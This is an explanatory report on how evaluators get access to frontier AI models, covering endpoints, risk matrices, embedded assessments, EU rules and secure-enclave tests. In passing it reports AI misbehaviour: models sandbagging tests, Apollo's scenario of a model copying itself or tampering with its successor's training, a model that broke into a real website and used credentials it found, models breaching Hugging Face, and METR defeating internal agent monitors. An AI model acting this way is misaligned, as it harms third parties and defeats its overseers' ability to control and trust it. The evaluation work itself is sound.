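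Hugging Face's leaders draw a broader conclusion. Co-founder Thomas Wolf considers unrestricted open-weight models vital for defence, according to The Stack's *We can't build a secure sandbox nor monitor our own model tests*. Delangue said in a statement published by OpenAI that AI safety "won’t be solved by any single company working in secret". Neither view is surprising, since the company's business depends on open models. Its practical advice is easier to accept because it comes from a problem the company had. Anyone who follows that advice should download the model well in advance, since the hub may be under attack when they need it.

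## Why proprietary models are rarely uploaded, and what evaluators get instead

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could share a closed model with chosen evaluators through a private repository, but neither is known to have shared a leading model this way. Evaluators usually query an endpoint that the developer runs. Since March 2026, a few evaluators have also worked inside developers' offices.

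### What a developer would risk

Theft is the most obvious risk. An evaluator who downloads the weights has a complete copy, and the developer can't reliably check whether the evaluator later deletes it. Hurel and colleagues cite research documenting dozens of ways to attack a company's weights. A developer with a large security team can guard against many of them, but most evaluators are small organisations and probably can't.

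An upload would also reveal the model's architecture and its inference code, which contains the methods that make the model fast and cheap to run. Even if the file were encrypted, its size would indicate roughly how many weights the model has. A 756-gigabyte file that stores each weight in one byte holds about 756 billion weights, very close to GLM-5.3's actual 753 billion. A competitor would have to guess how many bits the developer uses for each weight, but there are only a few common choices. The developer could hide the model's size by adding meaningless data to the file, but this would make an already huge download bigger.

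Endpoints can also leak some of this information. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who receives token probabilities may be able to work out a model's internal dimensions, using a method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. In its last step, a model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list had only two numbers, every score would be a weighted sum of those two, so once the evaluator had two different sets of scores, every later set would be a mixture of them. With a real model, the evaluator collects sets until new ones are only mixtures of earlier ones. The count at that point is the length of the internal list, which an evaluator with the configuration file could read directly. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to this work.

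Some closed models would be hard to run outside the developer's own systems. A model may need particular chips, as Gemini does, and also serving software that depends on internal tools no evaluator has. Adapting it to run elsewhere would take up engineers' time just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few people experienced in setting up secure outside access, and that those people may be too busy to help.

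Liability also deters developers from sharing weights. OpenAI has described one of the hacking tests in which Irregular mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one and used credentials it found to operate the site. If an evaluator had such an accident with its own copy of the weights, the developer could not switch the model off or read its logs, but the website's owner might still blame the developer. A contract would have to settle who pays, how the evaluator stores the weights and when it must delete them.

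Evaluators also have very little time to arrange all this. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator could easily spend that week renting suitable processors and getting the model to run properly.

### What an evaluator risks

A developer-run endpoint spares the developer most of these problems, but it exposes the evaluators' secret prompts to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have reason to protect these prompts. Even if the developer is honest, an engineer collecting old logs for training might include the prompts without knowing where they came from.

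Leaked test prompts could inflate a model's scores on tests of ability. They could also make the model look safer than it is, because it might learn to refuse those prompts and still answer similar ones.

The usual protection is zero data retention, a promise that the developer will not keep prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI says it has given this to evaluators "where needed". The evaluator normally can't check that the developer keeps the promise, and the terms may allow exceptions. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a system for customers with zero data retention that analyses their content for serious abuse, discards the content, and keeps narrowly defined signals about any abuse found. OpenAI designed this system for ordinary customers, and its evaluators may have different terms. But prompts about weapons or hacking are the most likely to trigger such a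 system, so evaluators have reason to ask what it would record.

Hardware that hides the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator could replace some of these promises.

### The RUSI taskforce's access-risk matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to work out which kinds of access create which risks. Hurel and colleagues published the results, including a matrix of access types and risks, in May 2026. They consulted 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, governments and civil society, both individually and in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The experts commented on drafts of the matrix between workshops, and other specialists helped review the paper in early 2026.

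The matrix has a row for each type of access and a column for each type of risk. The paper's summary counts six types of access and its main text counts seven, while the matrix itself has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. The seven categories of risk are:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, in which somebody learns enough about the training to build a similar model
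- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, in which an account still works after the evaluation ends

An eighth column covers weaponisation, which the paper treats as a possible outcome of the other risks. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access. "Medium" means that the access clearly helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. Three of the rows look like this:

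| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
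| Access persistence | Medium | – | High |

Theft by sending prompts has a medium rating because evaluator access helps the thief but isn't essential. A thief who gets hold of an evaluator's access key could send the model a huge number of questions, save the answers and train another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done it with OpenAI's models. The imitation is imperfect, and once the model is on sale, a thief could do much the same with an ordinary customer account. Evaluator access would help more before the launch, or if the endpoint returned the model's full reasoning, which customers often can't get.

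Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers limit queries, log each session and add hidden patterns to the model's text that would identify copies. Query limits also hinder honest evaluators, who may need to send thousands of prompts several times each.

The rating for jailbreaks by changing the model's internals is high because someone who can fine-tune the model can train away its refusals for everyone who later uses that copy. An attacker who can only send prompts has to get past the refusals again in each session. But removing the refusals may be the purpose of the evaluator's test, so the developer can't simply forbid it. Under the suggested controls, the evaluator fine-tunes the model in a closed environment for a limited time and agrees on how to report any weaknesses.

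Uploading the weights would let the evaluator read and change the model's internals outside any environment the developer controls. It would therefore rate high in both the second and third columns of the table.

Google supported the project, and staff from leading AI companies took part in the workshops. These companies have an interest in how people judge the risks of outside access, although the paper argues against blanket restrictions. The paper covers only closed models and leaves out specialised models and access by government regulators or law enforcement.

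The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. None of the paper's main examples involves a safety evaluator stealing a closed model. The matrix lists what could go wrong with each type of access but not what an evaluator could learn from it, so a developer can't use the matrix alone to decide whether the access is worth the risk.

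### Endpoints that developers run for evaluators

The endpoint an evaluator gets can differ a good deal from the one customers use. OpenAI gave testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The testers included METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

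OpenAI describes a broader set of tests for GPT-5. Evaluators tested its hacking and biology skills on versions with and without safeguards, so they could distinguish what the model could do from what it would refuse to do. Several organisations could also read its reasoning directly, which can expose "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A wrong answer to a chemistry question doesn't by itself show whether the model was unable to answer correctly or gave the wrong answer on purpose, but the reasoning might.

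OpenAI also let biology experts try a helpful-only version on scenarios they had devised. They judged how much the model would help an expert like them compared with a novice. This method can reveal practical problems that a fixed set of questions would miss, but it depends on the experts' guesses about what a novice would find difficult.

Government testers can get similar access over a longer period. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing by the American and British institutes and credits them with national security expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks outside assessments may be particularly useful for classified subjects, where developers may lack data or expertise.

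*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers may use their work in non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve anything before they publish it. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. METR and Irregular have published reports on GPT-5 after such a review, and Apollo has published one on o1.

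The definition of confidential information is broad and includes the outputs of any model or model version that OpenAI has not released to the public by the planned publication date. Helpful-only versions are not normally released, so a tester would still need permission to publish their outputs after the product launched. If OpenAI cancelled a model because of a tester's findings, the tester would need permission to explain what went wrong.

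The terms in another extract are less restrictive. Researchers can publish results from the publicly available version without approval, and the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. An evaluator who wants access to the next model may still hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass the company, because none of the contract extracts gives evaluators a right to be invited back.

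### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally. A model with harmful aims might run copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors all of its AI agents and how it responds to alerts. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

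The first two points are strong, because an evaluator using only an endpoint can't see the company's monitoring or how it responds to alerts. The third is weaker as an argument about timing, since an earlier checkpoint might also recognise when it is being tested. Working inside the company would still help if the evaluator could read records of how the model behaved during real work.

Evaluators still need to test the final checkpoint, because a model can change a great deal before release, as o3 did. An evaluator who saw only the early stages wouldn't know what the public had received.

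In a separate article, Apollo Research adds that an outside evaluator can protect the developer's secrets by examining sensitive material and publishing only a conclusion. It also points out that one evaluator could build expertise on deceptive models and use it at several companies. However, an evaluator working with several companies could also pass secrets between competitors, and readers who see only a conclusion can't check how the evaluator reached it.

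### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their access, and they couldn't send prompts to the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too few people to review the many records themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

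METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, something it could not have learned from an endpoint. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was using AI to develop models significantly faster. The report prompted concern in the field about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

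### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

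On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. Its protocols cover the secure workspace, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine OpenAI's control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
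| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

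According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample checkpoints from the training run and read records of what the model did. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four questions: whether training rewarded models for undermining control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have done it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The first and third depend on records that OpenAI doesn't normally show outsiders.

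Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use several OpenAI models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read their full reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's internal tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and must approve the people Transluce sends.

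Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. Those results will go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

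Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Its agreement doesn't let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

### Whether this is employee-like access

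Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a safety complaint might well stay silent under that rule.

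OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But these assessors can see training checkpoints, internal tests and records of misbehaviour that an outside tester wouldn't normally get through an endpoint. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, roughly agrees. He welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners, but worries OpenAI is backing away from the stronger pledge, which its announcement didn't mention.

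He also doubts whether Goodfire's work counts as independent assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI and the arrangement looks to him like contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still help make the models safer, but its work will give the public less independent evidence than a report written for outsiders.

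OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, so an evaluator could miss a change made after the evaluation ends. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body.

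Evaluators who work on site are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task, and helping them takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But those inspectors often have legal powers, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them.

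### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, developers who sign the Code commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Code makes exceptions, for example when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

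Hurel and colleagues note that, under the Code, evaluators are to receive "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. This does not require a developer to upload weights, and access through an endpoint or at the developer's offices could be enough.

The word "appropriate" is hard to interpret. The Code explains it with three phrases: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a more concrete level of access for each phrase.

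| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A large improvement in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

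"Information" includes details of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results, and it can matter as much as access to the model. For example, an evaluator who knows that the developer never tested attacks in Welsh can test those first.

Charnock and colleagues consider the length of access separately, because a week of white-box access may achieve less than a month of simple prompting. They describe a range from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Longer access lets evaluators design new tests and repeat runs that went wrong, but the developer may have to delay its launch.

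The proposal gives both sides clearer language for negotiating access. However, it is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and regulators might read it differently. Matching "best practice" with black-box access, the lowest level, could also encourage developers to offer nothing more. Casper and colleagues had already argued that audits need more than black-box access, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly argue for deeper evaluations, with technical safeguards for those done remotely.

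Even the new labels aren't fully settled. The RUSI paper uses the same three levels but counts access to a model's raw reasoning as AL2, while Charnock and colleagues say it can come with black-box access (AL1). A developer and an evaluator who wrote "AL1" into a contract could still disagree about whether it included the reasoning.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. Such an audit can show whether a company followed its own rules, but it doesn't necessarily involve testing a model.

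### Legal protection for independent testers

Evaluators with a contract have agreed with the developer on what they may do. Researchers who test a public product through an ordinary account have much less protection, because the developer's terms often forbid users from trying to get around safeguards, which a safety test requires. The developer could close their accounts or, in the worst case, sue them. The risk may deter researchers whom the company would never have invited.

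In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for outside safety testing. Developers would promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Security researchers have similar arrangements with many software companies. Developers may reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so the scheme needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't leave the decision entirely to the company being tested.

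Later proposals extend legal protections to evaluators with deeper access. Hurel and colleagues list liability waivers and safe-harbour clauses for good-faith research among the terms that developers and evaluators could agree on. They pair these with a requirement that the evaluator report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. Charnock and colleagues want legal protections settled before an embedded assessment begins, along with clear procedures to follow if a court or regulator demands the evaluator's findings.

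A developer can waive only its own legal claims. If a model under test breaks into another company's website, as in Irregular's test, a safe harbour from OpenAI wouldn't stop the website's owner from suing the evaluator or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Protection against such lawsuits and charges would have to come from legislation or insurance.

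## Testing secret models with secret prompts in secure enclaves

With a secure enclave, an evaluator can test a closed model without showing the developer the prompts or receiving the weights. The developer loads the weights and the evaluator loads the prompts into one machine that neither can look inside. In August 2026, Google announced that outside evaluators had tested a commercial Gemini model this way. The method worked, but the evaluators still had to trust Google in several respects.

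### How an enclave keeps data private

Anyone who rents a computer from a cloud company normally takes two risks. The company could read the customer's data in memory, or it could run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call these the problems of privacy and veracity. The solutions to both problems start with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each processor.

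The chip derives a private key and a matching public key from those numbers. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, an impostor could sign as if it were the chip, and none of the later checks could be trusted.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. Somebody who controls the host's operating system can still copy that memory but can't read the copy without the key. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

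Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Large language models also need a graphics processor, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first to support enclaves. Most of the extra running time comes from encrypting the data that the main processor and the H100 send each other.

### How each party checks the software

Encrypted memory is little help if the program inside sends the data to somebody else, so each party needs to know what the enclave is running. The machine starts up in layers: first the firmware, then the operating system, then the container with the application. Each layer calculates a hash of the next one before starting it. A common way to combine the hashes is:

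new measurement = hash(previous measurement, hash of the next layer)

Suppose someone at the cloud company changes one line of the operating system so that it copies every prompt to another machine. This changes the operating system's hash and every measurement that follows. The altered system can't hide the change, because the layer below measured the operating system before it started.

The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, a step called attestation. Each party supplies a random number for the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. A party that uses this key for its encrypted connection can be sure that its data will go to the enclave it has checked.

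A measurement is useful only to someone who knows the expected value. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code itself or rely on an auditor. If even one honest person publishes a different hash, everyone has reason to suspect a substitution. Each party compares the measurements with the expected values and sends its data only if they all match.

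A matching report identifies the software, but that software may still be insecure. If an enclave allowed remote login, an administrator could log in and change the program after the enclave had produced a valid report. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. The lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor, are closed-source, so both parties have to trust Intel or AMD. The parties can at least refuse versions of this code with known faults, because the chip's signature depends on which version it runs.

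### Approving code that contains secrets

Trask and colleagues explain the two-party case with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that accepts both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts it in an enclave, and both check the attestation before sending in their balances.

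This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In AI testing, neither side wants to show all its code, because a model's inference code contains trade secrets and an evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test looks for. Yet each side should see the other's code before approving it.

The proposed solution hides part of the code and restricts what that part can do. Inference code mostly calls standard operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch, for example to add two tables of numbers. The arrangement of those operations may be secret, but the operations themselves are public, and adding two tables can't send anything over a network. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive passages and let the evaluator read the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages call only operations on an approved list. The evaluator can hide parts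 of the scoring code under the same kind of rule.

Even with an approved list, secrets can leak through the results, which have to leave the enclave. Hidden scoring code could use ordinary arithmetic to turn some of the model's weights into a "score". If the enclave released only a percentage with two decimal places, the score would have 10,001 possible values and could carry about 13 bits, less than two 8-bit weights. A file with thousands of unrestricted numbers could carry far more, so the developer also needs to approve the form of the results.

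### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues' procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares the prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them launches an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
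3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test. They can skip this if both use a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its private files and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each party receives the other's visible code and proof that the hidden passages use only approved operations. It then approves the code or refuses.
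7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose.

They then shut the enclave down. The weights and prompts are already in the enclave at step 5, before either party approves the other's code. Keeping them safe at that stage depends on PySyft blocking anything that lacks both approvals, which is one reason the check at step 3 comes first.

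### Earlier trials with stand-in models and brain scans

OpenMined first tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave was an H100 machine on Microsoft's cloud.

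The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent the rest writing, checking and approving the code. They found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

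The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer of a closed model would not accept. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had yet used it to protect anything valuable.

Medicine was the next field to use enclaves. In MedPerf's standard set-up, a hospital runs the model on its own machines, where its staff could copy it. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 7 August that MedPerf could now run on Google's enclaves, so neither the hospitals nor Google could see the model's code or the patients' data. Researchers already use it to test brain-tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries. Such tests are needed because a model's accuracy can vary between institutions, and one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

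MedPerf's new arrangement protects the model's owner much better, but the hospital now has to send out its scans, though in encrypted form. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient data to a cloud company might still prefer the older method.

### The Gemini tests

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the Gemini tests on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* and referred readers to Trask and colleagues' technical report for the details. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest model in a family that Google had released in 2025. Its weights were real trade secrets, but losing them would have hurt Google much less than losing those of its best model.

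The first evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It used prompts that no model had processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Even the MLCommons working groups that wrote the hazard definitions had not shared them widely among their members.

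The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with one 80-gigabyte H100 and an Intel processor using TDX. Google sent the uncompressed weights into it over an encrypted connection and ran the model with its own serving software. AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged. In the general design, the evaluator receives only overall scores. Letting AVERI read the answers protected Google's secrets slightly less, but no more text left the enclave than a customer would get from an ordinary endpoint. Human judges could also catch mistakes that an automatic scorer might miss.

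Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on the same model, with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

The paper doesn't include safety scores for either test or the number of prompts the evaluators used, so the public learned that the method could protect two organisations' secrets, but not whether the model was safe. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which prohibit publishing unofficial results, may explain why the first test's scores are missing. They wouldn't explain the missing scores from the Singapore test, because its prompts weren't part of AILuminate.

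The paper also gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. It doesn't state whether Google's usual filters were running, so readers can't tell whether AVERI tested the bare model or something closer to the product. Its figure of less than 5% for the extra computing time comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and the team reported no measurement of its own.

The paper also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones serving Google's customers. An enclave could publish a hash of the weights it loaded, but that would help only if Google also proved which weights its public service used. AVERI could have sent non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compared the answers statistically. Google normally runs Gemini largely on its own chips, though, so small differences wouldn't have proved that the weights differed.

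### How far the evaluators had to trust Google

The paper admits three departures from the ideal procedure, and all of them weaken the protection for the evaluators' prompts.

Google couldn't run Gemini using only operations from open-source libraries, because rewriting the model's code would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some proprietary code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or restrict it to an approved list. The surrounding software can block outside connections, which might still have prevented the hidden code from sending data out. But AVERI was relying on that blocking alone, and the paper reports no attempt to get past it.

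AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare hashes. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the data, but here Google also owned the model and hosted the machine. In principle, it could have approved a false report without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

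Google's weights were better protected than the evaluators' test questions, because AVERI, the party Google needed to keep out, had no control over the machine or the attestation service. Most of the publicity, however, was about keeping the test questions private.

This was still considerably better than an ordinary endpoint. Prompts are most likely to leak by accident, and the enclave left no readable logs that could end up in training data. To steal the prompts, people at Google would have had to tamper with a system that outsiders were watching closely, and they would have gained only a better score on one benchmark. An evaluator can reasonably accept that risk for questions about hate speech, but a government probably shouldn't accept it for classified questions about weapons.

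A neutral host would solve part of the problem. In the 2024 trial, the machine belonged to Microsoft, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the checks. Google could also use an outside host for Gemini, but it would then have to put the model's weights in a competitor's data centre. Everyone who reported on the Gemini tests took part in them or worked for an organisation that did. An independent team trying to extract the prompts would provide better evidence.

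### Physical attacks published in 2025

Enclaves are weaker against people who have physical access to the machine, so it matters who owns the building. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Type of memory | Enclaves affected | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
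| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel design that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM came from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and the other two came mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The attacks exploited weaknesses in how the chips encrypt memory. For example, to save time, the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so an observer can look for patterns.

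TEE.fail is the most relevant to the Gemini tests because it works against TDX and newer memory. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, so an evaluator who followed every step of the procedure would still send it the prompts. They also showed that the extracted keys could undermine attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors.

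Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail, and the companies recommended physical security instead. That is a fair answer for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers on the internet, but it's much less helpful to an evaluator whose secrets are in the developer's building.

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory. That claim is too strong given the 2025 attacks, which their paper doesn't discuss. Nobody has reported such an attack in a real evaluation, and it would be hard to carry out unnoticed in a well-run data centre, but a company or government could easily afford the equipment.

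Physical attacks are also a risk with a neutral host. Moving Gemini to another company's building would protect the evaluators' prompts from Google but expose the weights to the host's staff. Google and the evaluators could reduce both risks by choosing a data centre with cameras and sealed machines, and by each sending an observer.

### Larger models and deeper tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on one graphics processor, but the models that worry evaluators most are much larger. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1 in an enclave. The model has about 744 billion parameters and needed eight H200 processors. In normal use, the enclave added 6.7% to the running time.

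Pour Demain also used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies out a model's internal activity. With the tool on, the enclave added 33.4% to the running time. The table breaks down the added time. Its figures appear to be for a model other than GLM-5.1, since the article lists separate percentages for GLM-5.1.

| Set-up | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
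| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM with its main shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The shortcut is a recording of the hundreds of instructions that the main processor sends for each token. vLLM normally replays the recording with one command, but a replay skips the steps that copy out internal activity, so vllm-lens has to switch the shortcut off. The main processor then sends every instruction separately across the encrypted link. The full set-up took almost five times as long as ordinary vLLM outside an enclave, and most of the delay came from losing the shortcut. McCann-Sayles and Verma think vllm-lens could keep the shortcut for layers the evaluator isn't examining.

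The researchers work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, but their results are only mildly favourable to the company. The results suggest that NVIDIA's figure of under 5% is slightly too low for large models, though the overhead is still small for ordinary prompting. They also show that an enclave can support white-box tests.

All eight processors were in one server. At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs three such servers, so the links between them need protection too. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model even when they are encrypted. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next.

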